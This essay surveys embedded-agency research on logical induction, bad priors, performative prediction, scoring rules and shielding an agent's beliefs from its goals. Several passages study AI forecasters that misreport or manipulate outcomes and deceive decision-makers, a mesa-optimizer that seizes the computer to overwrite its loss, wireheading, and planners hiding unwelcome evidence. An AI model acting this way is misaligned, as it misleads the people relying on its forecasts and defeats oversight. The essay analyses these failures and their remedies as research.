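Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, sets a standard that a computer can meet. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement proves true. The traders are programs that must compute their trades quickly. A computer meets the standard by setting prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

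For example, suppose no quick program can predict the remote digits of π better than chance. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.3, a simple trader could make a fortune by repeatedly selling those shares. The price must therefore settle near 0.1, well before anyone computes the digits. In the long run, the prices also converge to probabilities that are consistent with one another.

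This gives a meaning to the 0.5 in the two-lemma example. But the guarantees are about the long run. A trader may still make a limited profit, so the price of a particular lemma can be badly wrong when the agent needs it. Logical induction also doesn't determine which lemma the agent should check next. To choose one, the agent would have to combine the prices with something like the value of computation. The published algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

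### Pricing beliefs by those same beliefs

An agent with unlimited time would still have a problem if its world model were wrong, because it uses the model to decide whether the model needs improving.

Suppose a robot can take a corridor, which is worth 10 if open and 0 if blocked, or a longer route, which is worth 6. Checking the corridor first subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. The robot's world model gives a probability of 0.99 that the corridor is open. Checking would gain it 6 units one time in a hundred, so the robot values the check at 0.06 and skips it. If such corridors are really open only 80% of the time, the check was worth 1.2. An overconfident model therefore makes an agent undervalue the evidence that would correct it.

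Good's theorem doesn't protect the robot, because it relies on the agent's own probabilities, which are wrong in this case. It also doesn't help that the epistemic subsystem reports its actual estimates to the planner, because its estimate of the model's reliability comes from the same model.

This particular error won't last if the robot keeps records. After 100 trips it will have found about 20 blocked corridors instead of the one it expected, so it can lower its confidence.

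The opposite error is harder to correct. If the model gives a probability of only 0.01 that the corridor is open, the robot estimates that checking is worth 0.04 units and takes the long route. It never enters the corridor or looks down it, so it never records any evidence that the model is wrong. It gets 6 units a trip but would average 8.7 if it checked first.

### A prior that prevents exploration

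Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI can have this problem permanently. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter constructed a language in which the favoured programs describe a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. With the resulting prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so.

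For example, an agent might face a machine with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.1 each time. The agent is 99% sure that pressing the right button would end all rewards forever, and 1% sure that it would give a reward of 1 each time. The agent calculates that the right button has an expected reward of 0.01 per step, so it presses the left one. Both hypotheses predict the same results from the left button, so even after a million presses the agent is still 99% sure that the right button would end all rewards.

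The agent perfectly predicts what it sees. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant explain that a bad prior does only limited damage to prediction. If the agent gives the true hypothesis a weight w, its total loss under the logarithmic score exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log(1/w), however long it runs. With w = 0.01, the excess is at most 4.6. The total loss of reward has no such limit, and in this example it grows by 0.9 at every step if the second hypothesis is true.

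A designer could make the agent explore at random. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis with probability equal to the hypothesis's weight, then acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true. This agent would try the right button after about 100 picks on average. Demski and Garrabrant report that AIXI with this change eventually does as well as possible in any environment that acts like a computer program with access to random numbers. But this only means as well as possible from the agent's current position, so the result holds even if exploring has already ended all the agent's rewards.

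The agent's own comparison of expected values gives it no reason to press the right button. A designer who makes the agent explore overrules that comparison because she trusts her own beliefs more. If the button does end all rewards, she has made things much worse.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The agent with two buttons had at least considered the true hypothesis. A limited agent may never consider it, in which case realizability fails.

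Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent assumes that it lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the agent starts with even odds, it is 98% sure that the coin favours heads once there have been ten more heads than tails, and equally sure of the opposite once there have been ten more tails than heads. Over enough tosses of a fair coin, each side will repeatedly take a lead that large, so the agent will keep becoming almost certain of one falsehood and then of the other. At its most confident, it would pay nearly 60 cents for a bet worth 50. It also sees no value in an experiment that could show the coin to be fair, because it gives that possibility zero probability.

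Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong, including bad estimates of averages and of hidden causes. The limit on prediction losses still holds, but only relative to the best hypothesis the agent considers.

An embedded agent may seem unable to have the true hypothesis about its world. The agent is smaller than the world, and an exact model of the world would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself, and so on without end.

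An agent's model can include the agent without containing endless copies of it. Programmers can write a program that prints its own complete source code, and an agent's model can similarly refer to a program that behaves exactly as the agent does. Even a large world can have a short description, such as a few simple laws and a simple starting point, which might fit easily into an agent's memory. Being part of a world therefore doesn't by itself prevent an agent from containing an exact model of it.

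This is a good objection to the claim that an exact model is impossible, but it doesn't help a limited agent much. If the world contains a lot of random detail, no short description exists. If one does exist, the agent still has to find it and work out what it implies. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its world but work out their consequences only roughly. Such an agent satisfies realizability, but it is logically uncertain, so it still has to choose which consequences to compute.

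Adding the agent to its own model can also create new problems, as Wyeth and Hutter found when they let AIXI predict its own actions. They prefer reflective AIXI, which uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. An oracle answers questions that no ordinary program can always answer, such as whether another program will ever stop. Unlike an ordinary oracle, a reflective oracle can answer such questions about machines that consult it, because it answers at random whenever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents that use one can therefore include each other among their hypotheses. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that these agents know all the consequences of their beliefs. They never have to decide how long to think, so they offer little guidance to an agent that does.

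## What if a belief changes the fact it is about?

An embedded agent stores its beliefs in the world it is trying to describe, so a belief can affect the event it is about. The honest, the best-scoring and the most useful forecasts may then all differ, even if no part of the agent is trying to deceive another.

Suppose that an agent estimates the chance that a bank will suffer a run this month, and that the bank's customers can see the estimate. The higher it is, the more of them withdraw their money. If the agent's forecast is p, the real chance of a run is

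f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

An honest forecast must equal the chance that results from making it. Such a forecast is called a fixed-point prediction. Here the forecast p must satisfy p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so p = 0.6.

Under Brier's penalty, the expected loss works out at 0.3 − 0.1p. The loss falls steadily as the forecast rises, so the best-scoring forecast is 1:

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
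| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The loss is still (p − f)² + f(1 − f), but now the forecast also changes the second term, which measures the remaining uncertainty. Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 for misreporting, but it also raises the event's chance to 0.8, which makes the event easier to predict and lowers the second term from 0.24 to 0.16.

An agent that only wants to prevent a run would forecast 0, which leaves a 0.3 chance of a run. Trial and error can produce either kind of dishonesty without a scheming subagent. A program that tried every forecast many times would settle on 1 if it kept the forecast with the lowest average loss, and on 0 if it kept the one followed by the fewest runs.

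A single utility function doesn't make the agent honest either. Suppose a run costs the agent 10 units. The agent also uses its forecast to decide how much cash to keep ready, so errors cost another 50(p − f)². The honest forecast costs 6 units on average. The forecast with the lowest average cost is 0.4, which leads to a 0.5 chance of a run and costs 5.5. If the agent could announce one forecast to customers and privately use another, it would announce 0 and prepare for 0.3, at an average cost of 3.

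### Leap and Promotion

Greaves, who described Emily's epistemic bribe, also gave two cases in which a belief affects its own chance of being true. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he gives success a probability of p, his chance of success is p. Every forecast is therefore a fixed point, with an expected loss of p(1 − p). The loss is zero if he is certain he will make it or certain he will fall. Accuracy gives Bob no reason to prefer either of these beliefs, but he has an excellent practical reason to believe he will make it.

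In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If she gives her promotion a probability of p, its chance is 1 − p. The only fixed point is 0.5, so that is the only probability she can honestly hold, and it also has the lowest expected loss. Her ambition conflicts with both honesty and accuracy, because a probability of 0 would guarantee her promotion.

Konek and Levinstein judge a belief by its fit to the world, not by its effects, so they count every forecast in Leap as rational, but only a forecast of 0.5 in Promotion. They also describe a harsher boss, who will certainly promote Alice if her estimate is below 0.5 and certainly won't otherwise. No estimate is correct in this case, so they conclude that Alice will be irrational whatever she believes.

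The bank can have the same problem. Suppose the central bank guarantees all deposits only if the forecast chance of a run is above 0.5. The guarantee cuts the actual chance to 0.1, and without it the chance is 0.8. A forecast of 0.8 is then too high because it triggers the guarantee, and a forecast of 0.1 is too low because it doesn't.

The cause is the sudden jump at 0.5. If the chance changes continuously with the forecast, its graph must cross the line f = p somewhere, so at least one honest forecast exists. The central bank could remove the jump with a lottery whose chance of triggering the guarantee rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. A forecast of about 0.49 would then be correct.

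### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers call this effect performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a lender whose model rates an applicant as risky. The lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss on the data it brings about, and performatively stable if no other model would fit that same data better. In the bank example, the optimal forecast is 1 and the stable one is 0.6.

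The standards differ even when a forecast has little influence. In a simplified version of one of their examples, the chance that a coin lands heads is 0.5 + μ + ε(p − 0.5), where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The two forecasts are:

- Stable: 0.5 + μ / (1 − ε)
- Optimal: 0.5 + μ / (1 − 2ε)

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable forecast is about 0.63. The optimal forecast is 0.70, although the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time.

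Companies often respond to changing data by retraining their models. In the bank example, an agent that starts with a forecast of 0 observes a run rate of 0.3 and adopts that as its forecast. It then observes 0.45, then 0.525, and its forecast gets half as far from 0.6 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge.

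In Promotion, for example, an estimate of 0.2 leads to a chance of 0.8, and an estimate of 0.8 leads back to 0.2. Someone who moved her estimate only halfway toward the resulting chance would reach 0.5 in one step. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a form of retraining that similarly slows updates to prevent large jumps.

A stable forecast can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable models end up with the highest possible loss. Suppose the bank's customers react more strongly, so that the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8p. Retraining leads to the fixed point at 0.5, where the expected Brier loss is 0.25. Every other forecast scores better. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both have a loss of only 0.1, although a forecast of 0 would lead to a run 10% of the time and a forecast of 1 would lead to one 90%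 of the time.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence the data and whose forecasts are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It also raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. The jumpier bank gives a reason to doubt that they are, because a forecast of 0.5 would match the observed frequency of runs perfectly but cause five times as many runs as a forecast of 0.

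### Why proper scoring rules don't guarantee honesty

The best-scoring forecast for the bank is dishonest, and this is typical. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. It also proves that if the world's response to forecasts is drawn from a suitably smooth random distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

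If the agent raises its forecast from the honest 0.6 to 0.61, the chance of a run rises to 0.605. The error of 0.005 adds 0.000025 to the expected loss, but the drop in uncertainty reduces it by 0.001025. For small misreports, the added loss grows with the square of the misreport, while the reduction is proportional to the misreport, so misreporting slightly nearly always lowers the expected loss. Under Brier's penalty, the exceptions are a fixed point at exactly 0.5, as in Promotion, and a fixed point where small changes in the forecast have no effect.

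Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error. Under Brier's penalty, if the chance changes by at most s for each unit of change in the forecast, the best-scoring forecast p is wrong by at most s × |p − 0.5|. In the bank example, the bound is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2.

For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. For example, a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast could lead the agent to forecast 0.62 when the chance of a run is 0.61. But this rule would penalize an error near 0.7 about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 0.5, so an agent trained with it might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such small errors has a similar drawback, and that no rule can guarantee them for questions with more than two possible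 answers.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. He added audits to the model and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

Even an agent that made only honest forecasts might have a choice. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, the honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any above it, so the bank's fate may depend on where the agent happened to start. Under Brier's penalty, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.09. The agent could therefore let its goal decide between them and choose 0.1 without giving up any accuracy. (A dishonest forecast of 1 would score better than either, with a loss of about 0.05.)

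### Forecasting each possible response

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of Covid. A forecast of many infections can prevent them by leading the government to impose social distancing, but the forecaster can correctly predict few infections with distancing and many without it. Similarly, the agent can say that the chance of a run is 0.1 with the central bank's guarantee and 0.8 without it. Both statements are correct whatever the central bank does, as long as the forecast affects customers only through the guarantee.

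A planner needs forecasts of this kind, but they give a forecaster another way to influence events. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells an example by Othman and Sandholm that can be adapted to a bank run. Suppose the central bank must choose between rescue plan A, which leaves a 0.5 chance of a run, and plan B, which leaves a 0.75 chance. An honest forecaster leads the central bank to choose A and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the chance under A is 0.8, the central bank chooses B, and the forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.19. Nobody can penalize the lie, because nobody finds out what would have happened under A.

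Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and rewarding each for the difference between its own score and the average of the others' scores. In one version, the central bank believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan. If two forecasters both exaggerate the danger of A, either can gain by telling the truth. The central bank then chooses A, and the honest forecaster has a loss of 0.25 while its rival has 0.34. Steering the central bank towards B no longer helps a forecaster, because the outcome becomes easier for both of them to predict.

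Hudson's main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training with this objective improved predictions and decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

As another remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the chance that it brings about. For the bank, the penalty would be only (p − f)², where p is the forecast and f is the resulting chance of a run. The scorer can't observe f directly, but if two similar banks react independently to the same forecast, the product of the forecast's two errors equals (p − f)² on average. The expected penalty is then 0 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1, so the agent no longer gains by making a run more predictable.

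### Training one instance at a time

A learning program could reduce its prediction error by changing the world as well as by changing its beliefs. Abram Demski, a coauthor of *Embedded Agency*, asked in *Partial Agency* (2019) why such programs usually change only their beliefs. He answered that ordinary training doesn't reward the program for its influence on events.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a program in the direction that reduces its loss. In the bank example, the full slope of the expected loss is

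2(p − f) + (1 − 2p) × f′(p)

where f′(p) is the rate at which the chance of a run changes with the forecast. The part 2(p − f) is the slope when the chance stays fixed, and the rest comes from the customers' reaction. In ordinary training, the program makes a forecast, sees whether there was a run, and adjusts itself as if the result would have been the same whatever it had said. On average, these adjustments follow only 2(p − f), as if someone had stopped the gradient on the path that runs through the customers. Since 2(p − f) is zero at 0.6, the program learns the honest forecast. The full slope there is −0.1, which would push the forecast up towards 1.

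Treutlein and Hudson made this connection explicit in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. In a later paper with Oesterheld, they proved that this kind of gradient descent converges under suitable conditions.

Demski was mainly concerned with forecasts that make later questions easier. Suppose the chance of a run on Monday is 0.6 whatever the program forecasts, but a forecast of 0.9 would cause so much panic that a run on Tuesday became 95% likely. The exaggeration would add 0.09 to Monday's expected loss and lower Tuesday's from 0.24 to about 0.05. The total loss would fall, but training treats each day separately. On Monday, it weakens the connections that produced the exaggeration. On Tuesday, it strengthens whichever connections predicted the run, including any that had nothing to do with causing it. Demski compares these to parasites, because they are strengthened by the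 manipulation without being weakened for producing it. As they grow stronger, the program tends to stop manipulating.

Hudson's rival forecasters have much the same effect, because a forecaster that makes an event more predictable helps its competitors as much as itself. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, so a program trained this way could learn to make a less accurate forecast on Monday in order to make a more accurate one on Tuesday.

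Demski's term "partial agency" describes a system that optimizes through some of its channels of influence and ignores others. Another of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the standard equilibrium, each driver takes the other's strategy as given, so neither tries to win by building a reputation for never swerving. Demski tentatively concluded that learning produces partial agency by default, because a learner needs to do similar things repeatedly and get feedback each time.

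Wei Dai, commenting on *Partial Agency*, objected that this kind of training discourages a program from manipulating later questions but might not stop it from tampering with the current one. Training could produce a mesa-optimizer that aims for a low number in the memory location that records its loss. It would answer questions well until it could take over the computer, then overwrite either that number or the stored correct answer.

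Another commenter thought this unlikely because a mesa-optimizer would probably have a simple aim that it could define in terms of its inputs. Avoiding pain is such an aim, while spreading one's DNA requires a complicated model of the world. Wei Dai replied that a simple aim might do worse on varied questions, so enough training could favour a more complicated one. Demski accepted that ignoring the effects on later questions may be a weaker condition than changing only one's beliefs to fit the world.

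Hudson lists other ways a predictor could start to exploit its influence. It might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might select whole models by their track records, which would favour a model that always forecast a run. A model trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not have affected, might behave differently once it learned that its forecasts could affect events.

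Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about a prediction machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. In a late episode, the machine influences someone's personality at the expense of its short-term accuracy. One reader disliked this episode because it seemed to contradict the rest of the story. Training on each prediction separately would discourage such behaviour, but a mesa-optimizer with longer-term aims might still engage in it.

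### The five-and-ten problem

An embedded agent may also have beliefs about what it will do, and these can affect its choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe how this can go wrong in a very easy decision, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program. It chooses by looking for a proof of what it would get from each bill, and then takes the bill with the higher figure. Suppose that it finds a proof of this statement:

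*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.*

It will then take the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So if the agent can prove the statement, the statement is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that such a proof exists. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The agent can follow the reasoning in the previous paragraph, so it can prove the statement, and if it finds this proof first, it will take the $5. Nothing it has proved is false, but it mistakenly treats a logical "if" as a prediction of what would happen if it acted differently.

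Probabilities don't solve the problem by themselves. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the expected value of taking the $10 depends on a conditional probability of 0/0, which is undefined. The rules of probability therefore allow it to believe that the $10 bill is worthless. If it believes this, it will take the $5 and, like the agent with two buttons, never see evidence against its belief. Boeken and colleagues distinguish between forecasts that are correct for the actions an agent might take and forecasts that are also correct for the actions it won't. This agent's forecasts are correct only for taking the $5, but to choose well it also needs a correct forecast for taking the $10.

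The forecaster who lied about plan A exploited the same lack of evidence. Random exploration can help here too, since Hudson credits Chen and colleagues with showing in 2011 that a decision-maker can get accurate conditional forecasts by giving every action some chance of being chosen. An agent that took each bill at least 1% of the time would learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. After that, taking the $5 bill 1% of the time would reduce its winnings by an average of only 5 cents per decision.

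But a central bank could hardly adopt its worst plan in one crisis out of a hundred, and with a much smaller probability it would need far more crises to learn anything. The results could also be misleading. If customers panicked when they learned that the central bank had chosen its plan by lottery, the outcome wouldn't show what the same plan would have done if the central bank had chosen it deliberately.

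## Should the epistemic part be shielded from the agent's goals?

If rewards shape an agent's beliefs directly, the agent may come to believe whatever is pleasant. A common safeguard is to let only prediction errors change the epistemic subsystem. But an epistemic subsystem with limited time and memory also has to prioritize the facts that matter, and which facts matter depends on the agent's goals. The best compromise is to use the goals to select which questions the subsystem investigates, without letting them influence its conclusions.

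### Why learning to act seems to need a model

Abram Demski's 2019 essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* argues for separating the epistemic part from the agent's goals, based on how learning works. Credit assignment means turning feedback into improvements. After a good or bad result, an agent has to work out which parts of its strategy to change and in which direction.

Shielding is easy for predictions because the outcome itself determines which way to adjust them. If a forecaster gives rain a chance of 0.6, a higher forecast would score better if it rains, and a lower one would score better if it stays dry. Demski therefore describes predictive learning as getting its updates "for free".

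Actions are harder to evaluate. Suppose a delivery robot takes the stairs and gets a reward of 4. It doesn't know what reward it would have got for taking the lift, so it can't tell whether 4 is a good result. It may not even know which action led to the reward. In Demski's example, an agent takes the critical action at time 12 and sees the reward at time 32, after doing many other things.

A model can help with both difficulties. When a company's profits fall, its managers usually know whether sales dropped or costs rose, and which part of the production line was responsible. They can also recognize when a recession is the cause, in which case lower profits may not show whether their strategy is good.

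Actor-critic learning, a standard machine learning method, uses a very simple model of this kind. The "critic" predicts the total future reward, and the "actor" chooses what to do. If the critic predicts 4.5 while the robot is in the lobby but only 4 once it starts up the stairs, the actor becomes less likely to choose the stairs. Demski points out that the critic is learning to make predictions, even though researchers call the method model-free because it doesn't predict the robot's next observation.

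Demski conjectured that learning to act always relies on learning to predict, or on predictions that a designer has built in. An agent would then need an epistemic tier that learns from its prediction errors and a goal-directed tier that learns from the epistemic tier's estimates. He called the essay "slightly crazy" and didn't claim to believe all of it with high probability.

### How rewards can corrupt beliefs

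The critic and the actor have to learn differently. If the critic learned to make its predictions higher instead of more accurate, it would soon predict success whatever the robot did, and the actor would learn nothing from it.

Steven Byrnes gives a human example in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). Ned is camping in the Australian outback when he hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a spider. Suppose the unpleasant experience weakens everything in his brain that led to it. He will find camping there less appealing, which is a sensible lesson. But he will also be less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system will be less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes thinks that brains keep the main reward signal away from much of their processing to prevent this.

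The separation between the epistemic and goal-directed parts may be incomplete in people. Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* considers people who are fairly sure they are behind on their taxes and dread opening their budgeting program to check. It speculates that rewards can train some, but not all, of the brain circuits that deal with taxes. If rewards could train all of them, people could teach themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would change their minds. But the example doesn't require a false belief, because someone can avoid the program while correctly believing that she is behind.

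Demski gives an older example from computing. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on classifier systems, in which many small rules activated one another. Rules that produced good results received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. But a rule could accumulate money by activating useful rules without contributing anything itself. Researchers found these parasitic rules difficult to eliminate.

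This history makes Demski wary of letting usefulness affect beliefs, but he doesn't think an agent can ignore usefulness either. The epistemic subsystem should spend its computing time on important predictions, so the goal-directed subsystem has to influence it somehow. Any such influence might let the goal-directed subsystem corrupt the agent's beliefs.

### Can an agent learn from rewards alone?

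In the comments on *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Rohin Shah questioned the first step of the argument. He pointed to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that adjusts its choices using rewards alone. After each trial, it makes the action it took more likely, in proportion to the reward.

Suppose that the robot is equally likely to take the lift, which earns 5, or the stairs, which earn 4. Let x be the strength of its preference for the lift, with a chance of taking the lift of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The algorithm changes x in proportion to these amounts:

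- After taking the lift: 5 × 0.5 = +2.5
- After taking the stairs: −4 × 0.5 = −2

The average change is +0.25, so the robot gradually learns to take the lift. It can do this without information about the reward the other choice would have brought on a particular trip. But each change differs from the average by 2.25, so the robot needs many trips for the difference between the rewards to become clear.

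A critic removes this noise. If it predicts a reward of 4.5, the robot can learn from the difference between each reward and the prediction. The lift then produces a change of 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25, and the stairs produce −(−0.5) × 0.5, which is also +0.25. Every trip now moves the robot's preference by the right amount. The robot could learn without a prediction here, but the prediction makes learning much faster.

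Demski at first replied that REINFORCE depends on dividing experience into episodes, such as separate games of chess, and crediting each reward to the actions in the same episode. An animal can't divide its life that way. Shah suggested crediting every earlier action, with less credit for older ones. If the credit fell by 10% with each step back in time, the action at time 12 would get about 12% of the credit for the payoff at time 32.

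This changed Demski's mind, because actions that were wrongly blamed on some occasions would be wrongly praised on others, and the errors could average out. He called the method a "plausible counterexample" to his claim. He still thought the method might work only if the agent encountered the same situations repeatedly, and the revised essay warns that the averaging could take longer than the universe will last.

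The essay discusses another attempt, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His agent sometimes changes its strategy, then compares its average reward since the change with its lifetime average. If the recent average is worse, it undoes the change. Demski compares this to getting amnesia after a rough period. The method fails completely if all rewards fall steadily over time, because even an excellent change will seem to have made things worse.

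Evolution learns behaviour without a model. Each creature's success in reproducing shows directly how good its genes are. But an animal can't learn this way during its own lifetime, because the method depends on some animals dying without offspring.

Demski's argument explains why a designer would want an agent to have a separate world model: a robot can't practically make thousands of trips to learn what it could reasonably have predicted after one or two. The argument doesn't prove that every agent needs such a model.

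### Would an agent keep its own shield?

Demski had argued for the two-tier design, but he disliked it. An agent with this design tries to maximize utility in the world and accuracy in its beliefs. He complained that this was "two different consequentialist agents", each of which chooses by results.

He worried that such a design might not tile. A design tiles if an agent built to it would choose the same design for its successors, including later versions of itself. If the goal-directed part controlled the redesign, it might remove a restriction that didn't serve its goal. The agent would then lose the accurate predictions that had made it effective.

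One commenter offered himself as a counterexample because he wanted his own beliefs to be accurate. He regarded his epistemic system as a tool, like a pocket calculator, that could help him reach his goals without sharing them.

The calculator reply works if the agent's goal concerns the world. Suppose a robot can give its successor an accurate map or a flattering one. With the accurate map, the successor will make 9 deliveries. With the flattering map, it will make 5 but believe it has made 12. A robot that wants deliveries will choose the accurate map, so the design tiles (the successor inherits it), but a robot that wants its successor to report as many deliveries as possible will choose the flattering one.

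The commenter was less confident about an agent that is still learning. Early in training, it is too stupid to corrupt its epistemic system. Late in training, it may have goals about a world that doesn't depend on its beliefs, which would give it its own reasons to want accuracy. In between, it might be clever enough to interfere but not yet have a good reason to refrain. Demski agreed that this middle period was dangerous. He added that a much more intelligent agent might discover false beliefs that really were worth having, such as the car seller's overconfidence. The design would then fail to tile, but for a reason the agent's own goal supports.

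Another commenter thought Demski had made the predictor sound too much like an agent. An ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to improve its accuracy, and doesn't search for ways to make itself accurate. Demski agreed that he had exaggerated. He now described an agent built on machinery that isn't an agent and never plans ahead to make its predictions come true. He still thought that the agent needs this machinery but can't have complete freedom to change it, because the agent might wirehead.

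That answers the complaint about two agents, but the commenter also noticed that people sometimes search for ways to reason. Someone solving an integral tries different algebraic manipulations and looks for one that helps. Demski thought highly capable agents would need to do this too. The goal-directed part might then favour lines of reasoning that made its own performance look good. A partial remedy is to let it choose which steps to try but not decide whether they are valid, though it could still avoid proving an unwelcome result.

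### A planner with no secrets

In the same discussion, Demski also suggested, as a safeguard, giving the epistemic part information about what the goal-directed part is planning, so that it can take the plan into account when it interprets the evidence. In theory, a planner that uses a logical inductor can't reliably fool it, as long as nothing corrupts the inductor's hardware or inputs.

Suppose a robot's battery has a 0.5 chance of being sound, and the planner's goal is for the epistemic part to believe that it is. The planner tests the battery and passes on the result only if it is good. If the epistemic part has no information about the test, its estimate will rise to 1 after a good result and stay at 0.5 when no result arrives. Its average estimate will be 0.75, which is too high.

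If it knows that the planner always tests the battery and hides bad results, silence tells it that the battery is faulty. If the planner carries out the test only half the time, silence is weaker evidence and the correct estimate is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

In both cases, the estimate is right on average and the planner gains nothing by hiding results. This is a more general version of Shah's earlier proposal to show the epistemic subsystem what the cleaning robot had done, because a plan can reveal a trick before the agent acts.

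Like Shah's proposal, the safeguard fails if the planner is too clever for the epistemic part to understand. It also fails if the planner can rewrite the stored probability, so Demski's proviso about hardware and inputs is very important for an embedded agent.

### Choosing questions without choosing answers

The commenter who compared his beliefs to a calculator also described how brains might let goals influence learning without giving them full control. A person's goals affect where she looks, what she reads and whom she talks to. They may also affect how strongly she learns from an experience and which memories her brain replays. He thought that built-in processes mark some things as important whether or not she wants that, which makes it harder for her goals to suppress bad news.

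Choosing a question is relatively safe for an agent that updates correctly. Let h be a hypothesis and e a possible answer. The rules of probability require that

P(h) = Σ P(e) × P(h | e)

A planner that wants the agent to believe h can choose any question it likes, but it can't expect the answer to raise the agent's probability for h on average, because the agent's present probability already equals the average of the probabilities it might have after learning the answer. The planner can, however, favour h by choosing which answers to pass on, as the hidden battery tests show.

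Letting an agent's goals adjust how fast it learns can be safe or unsafe. Suppose that a robot's deliveries succeed half the time, and it keeps an estimate p of the success rate, moving p a fraction r of the way towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. If it uses r = 0.2 for important deliveries and r = 0.05 for routine ones, p will still average 0.5 as long as both kinds have the same success rate, because importance affects only how fast p moves, and the outcome determines the direction.

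Now suppose that the planner sets r after seeing the result, using 0.2 for successes and 0.05 for failures. The estimate settles around the point where upward and downward movements balance:

0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.05 × p

This gives p = 0.8, although every adjustment moved the estimate towards an actual outcome. A designer can prevent this by making the planner set the learning rate before it sees the result.

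A planner that can only choose which questions the agent investigates can still leave the agent ignorant. The person who won't open her budgeting program may have honest beliefs about her taxes but still miss the deadline. She has good reason to look if her goal is to avoid penalties, but she will keep putting it off if her brain rewards her for avoiding unpleasant feelings. Shielding her beliefs doesn't correct this, because the fault is in what she is trying to achieve.

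### When belief updates depend on the goal

Separating beliefs from goals assumes that an agent can update its beliefs without considering what it wants. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on *The Credit Assignment Problem*, wrote that this isn't true in her framework for reinforcement learning. Her agents use incomplete hypotheses, which describe some features of the world and leave others open. She said the right way to update these beliefs depends on the utility function, and in some sense even on the agent's policy.

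Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and unknown mix of 60 black and yellow ones, suggests why. Suppose that an agent judges each plan by its lowest possible chance of winning. It will learn whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, it will bet on red or black. Its guaranteed chances depend on what happens if the ball is yellow:

| If the ball is yellow | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black |
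|---|---|---|
| The agent wins nothing | 1/3 | 0 |
| The agent wins the prize | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent should plan to bet on red in the first case and on black in the second. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, its evidence is the same in both cases. It can therefore follow its best plan only if its update records what it would have won if the ball had been yellow, as well as which colours are still possible.

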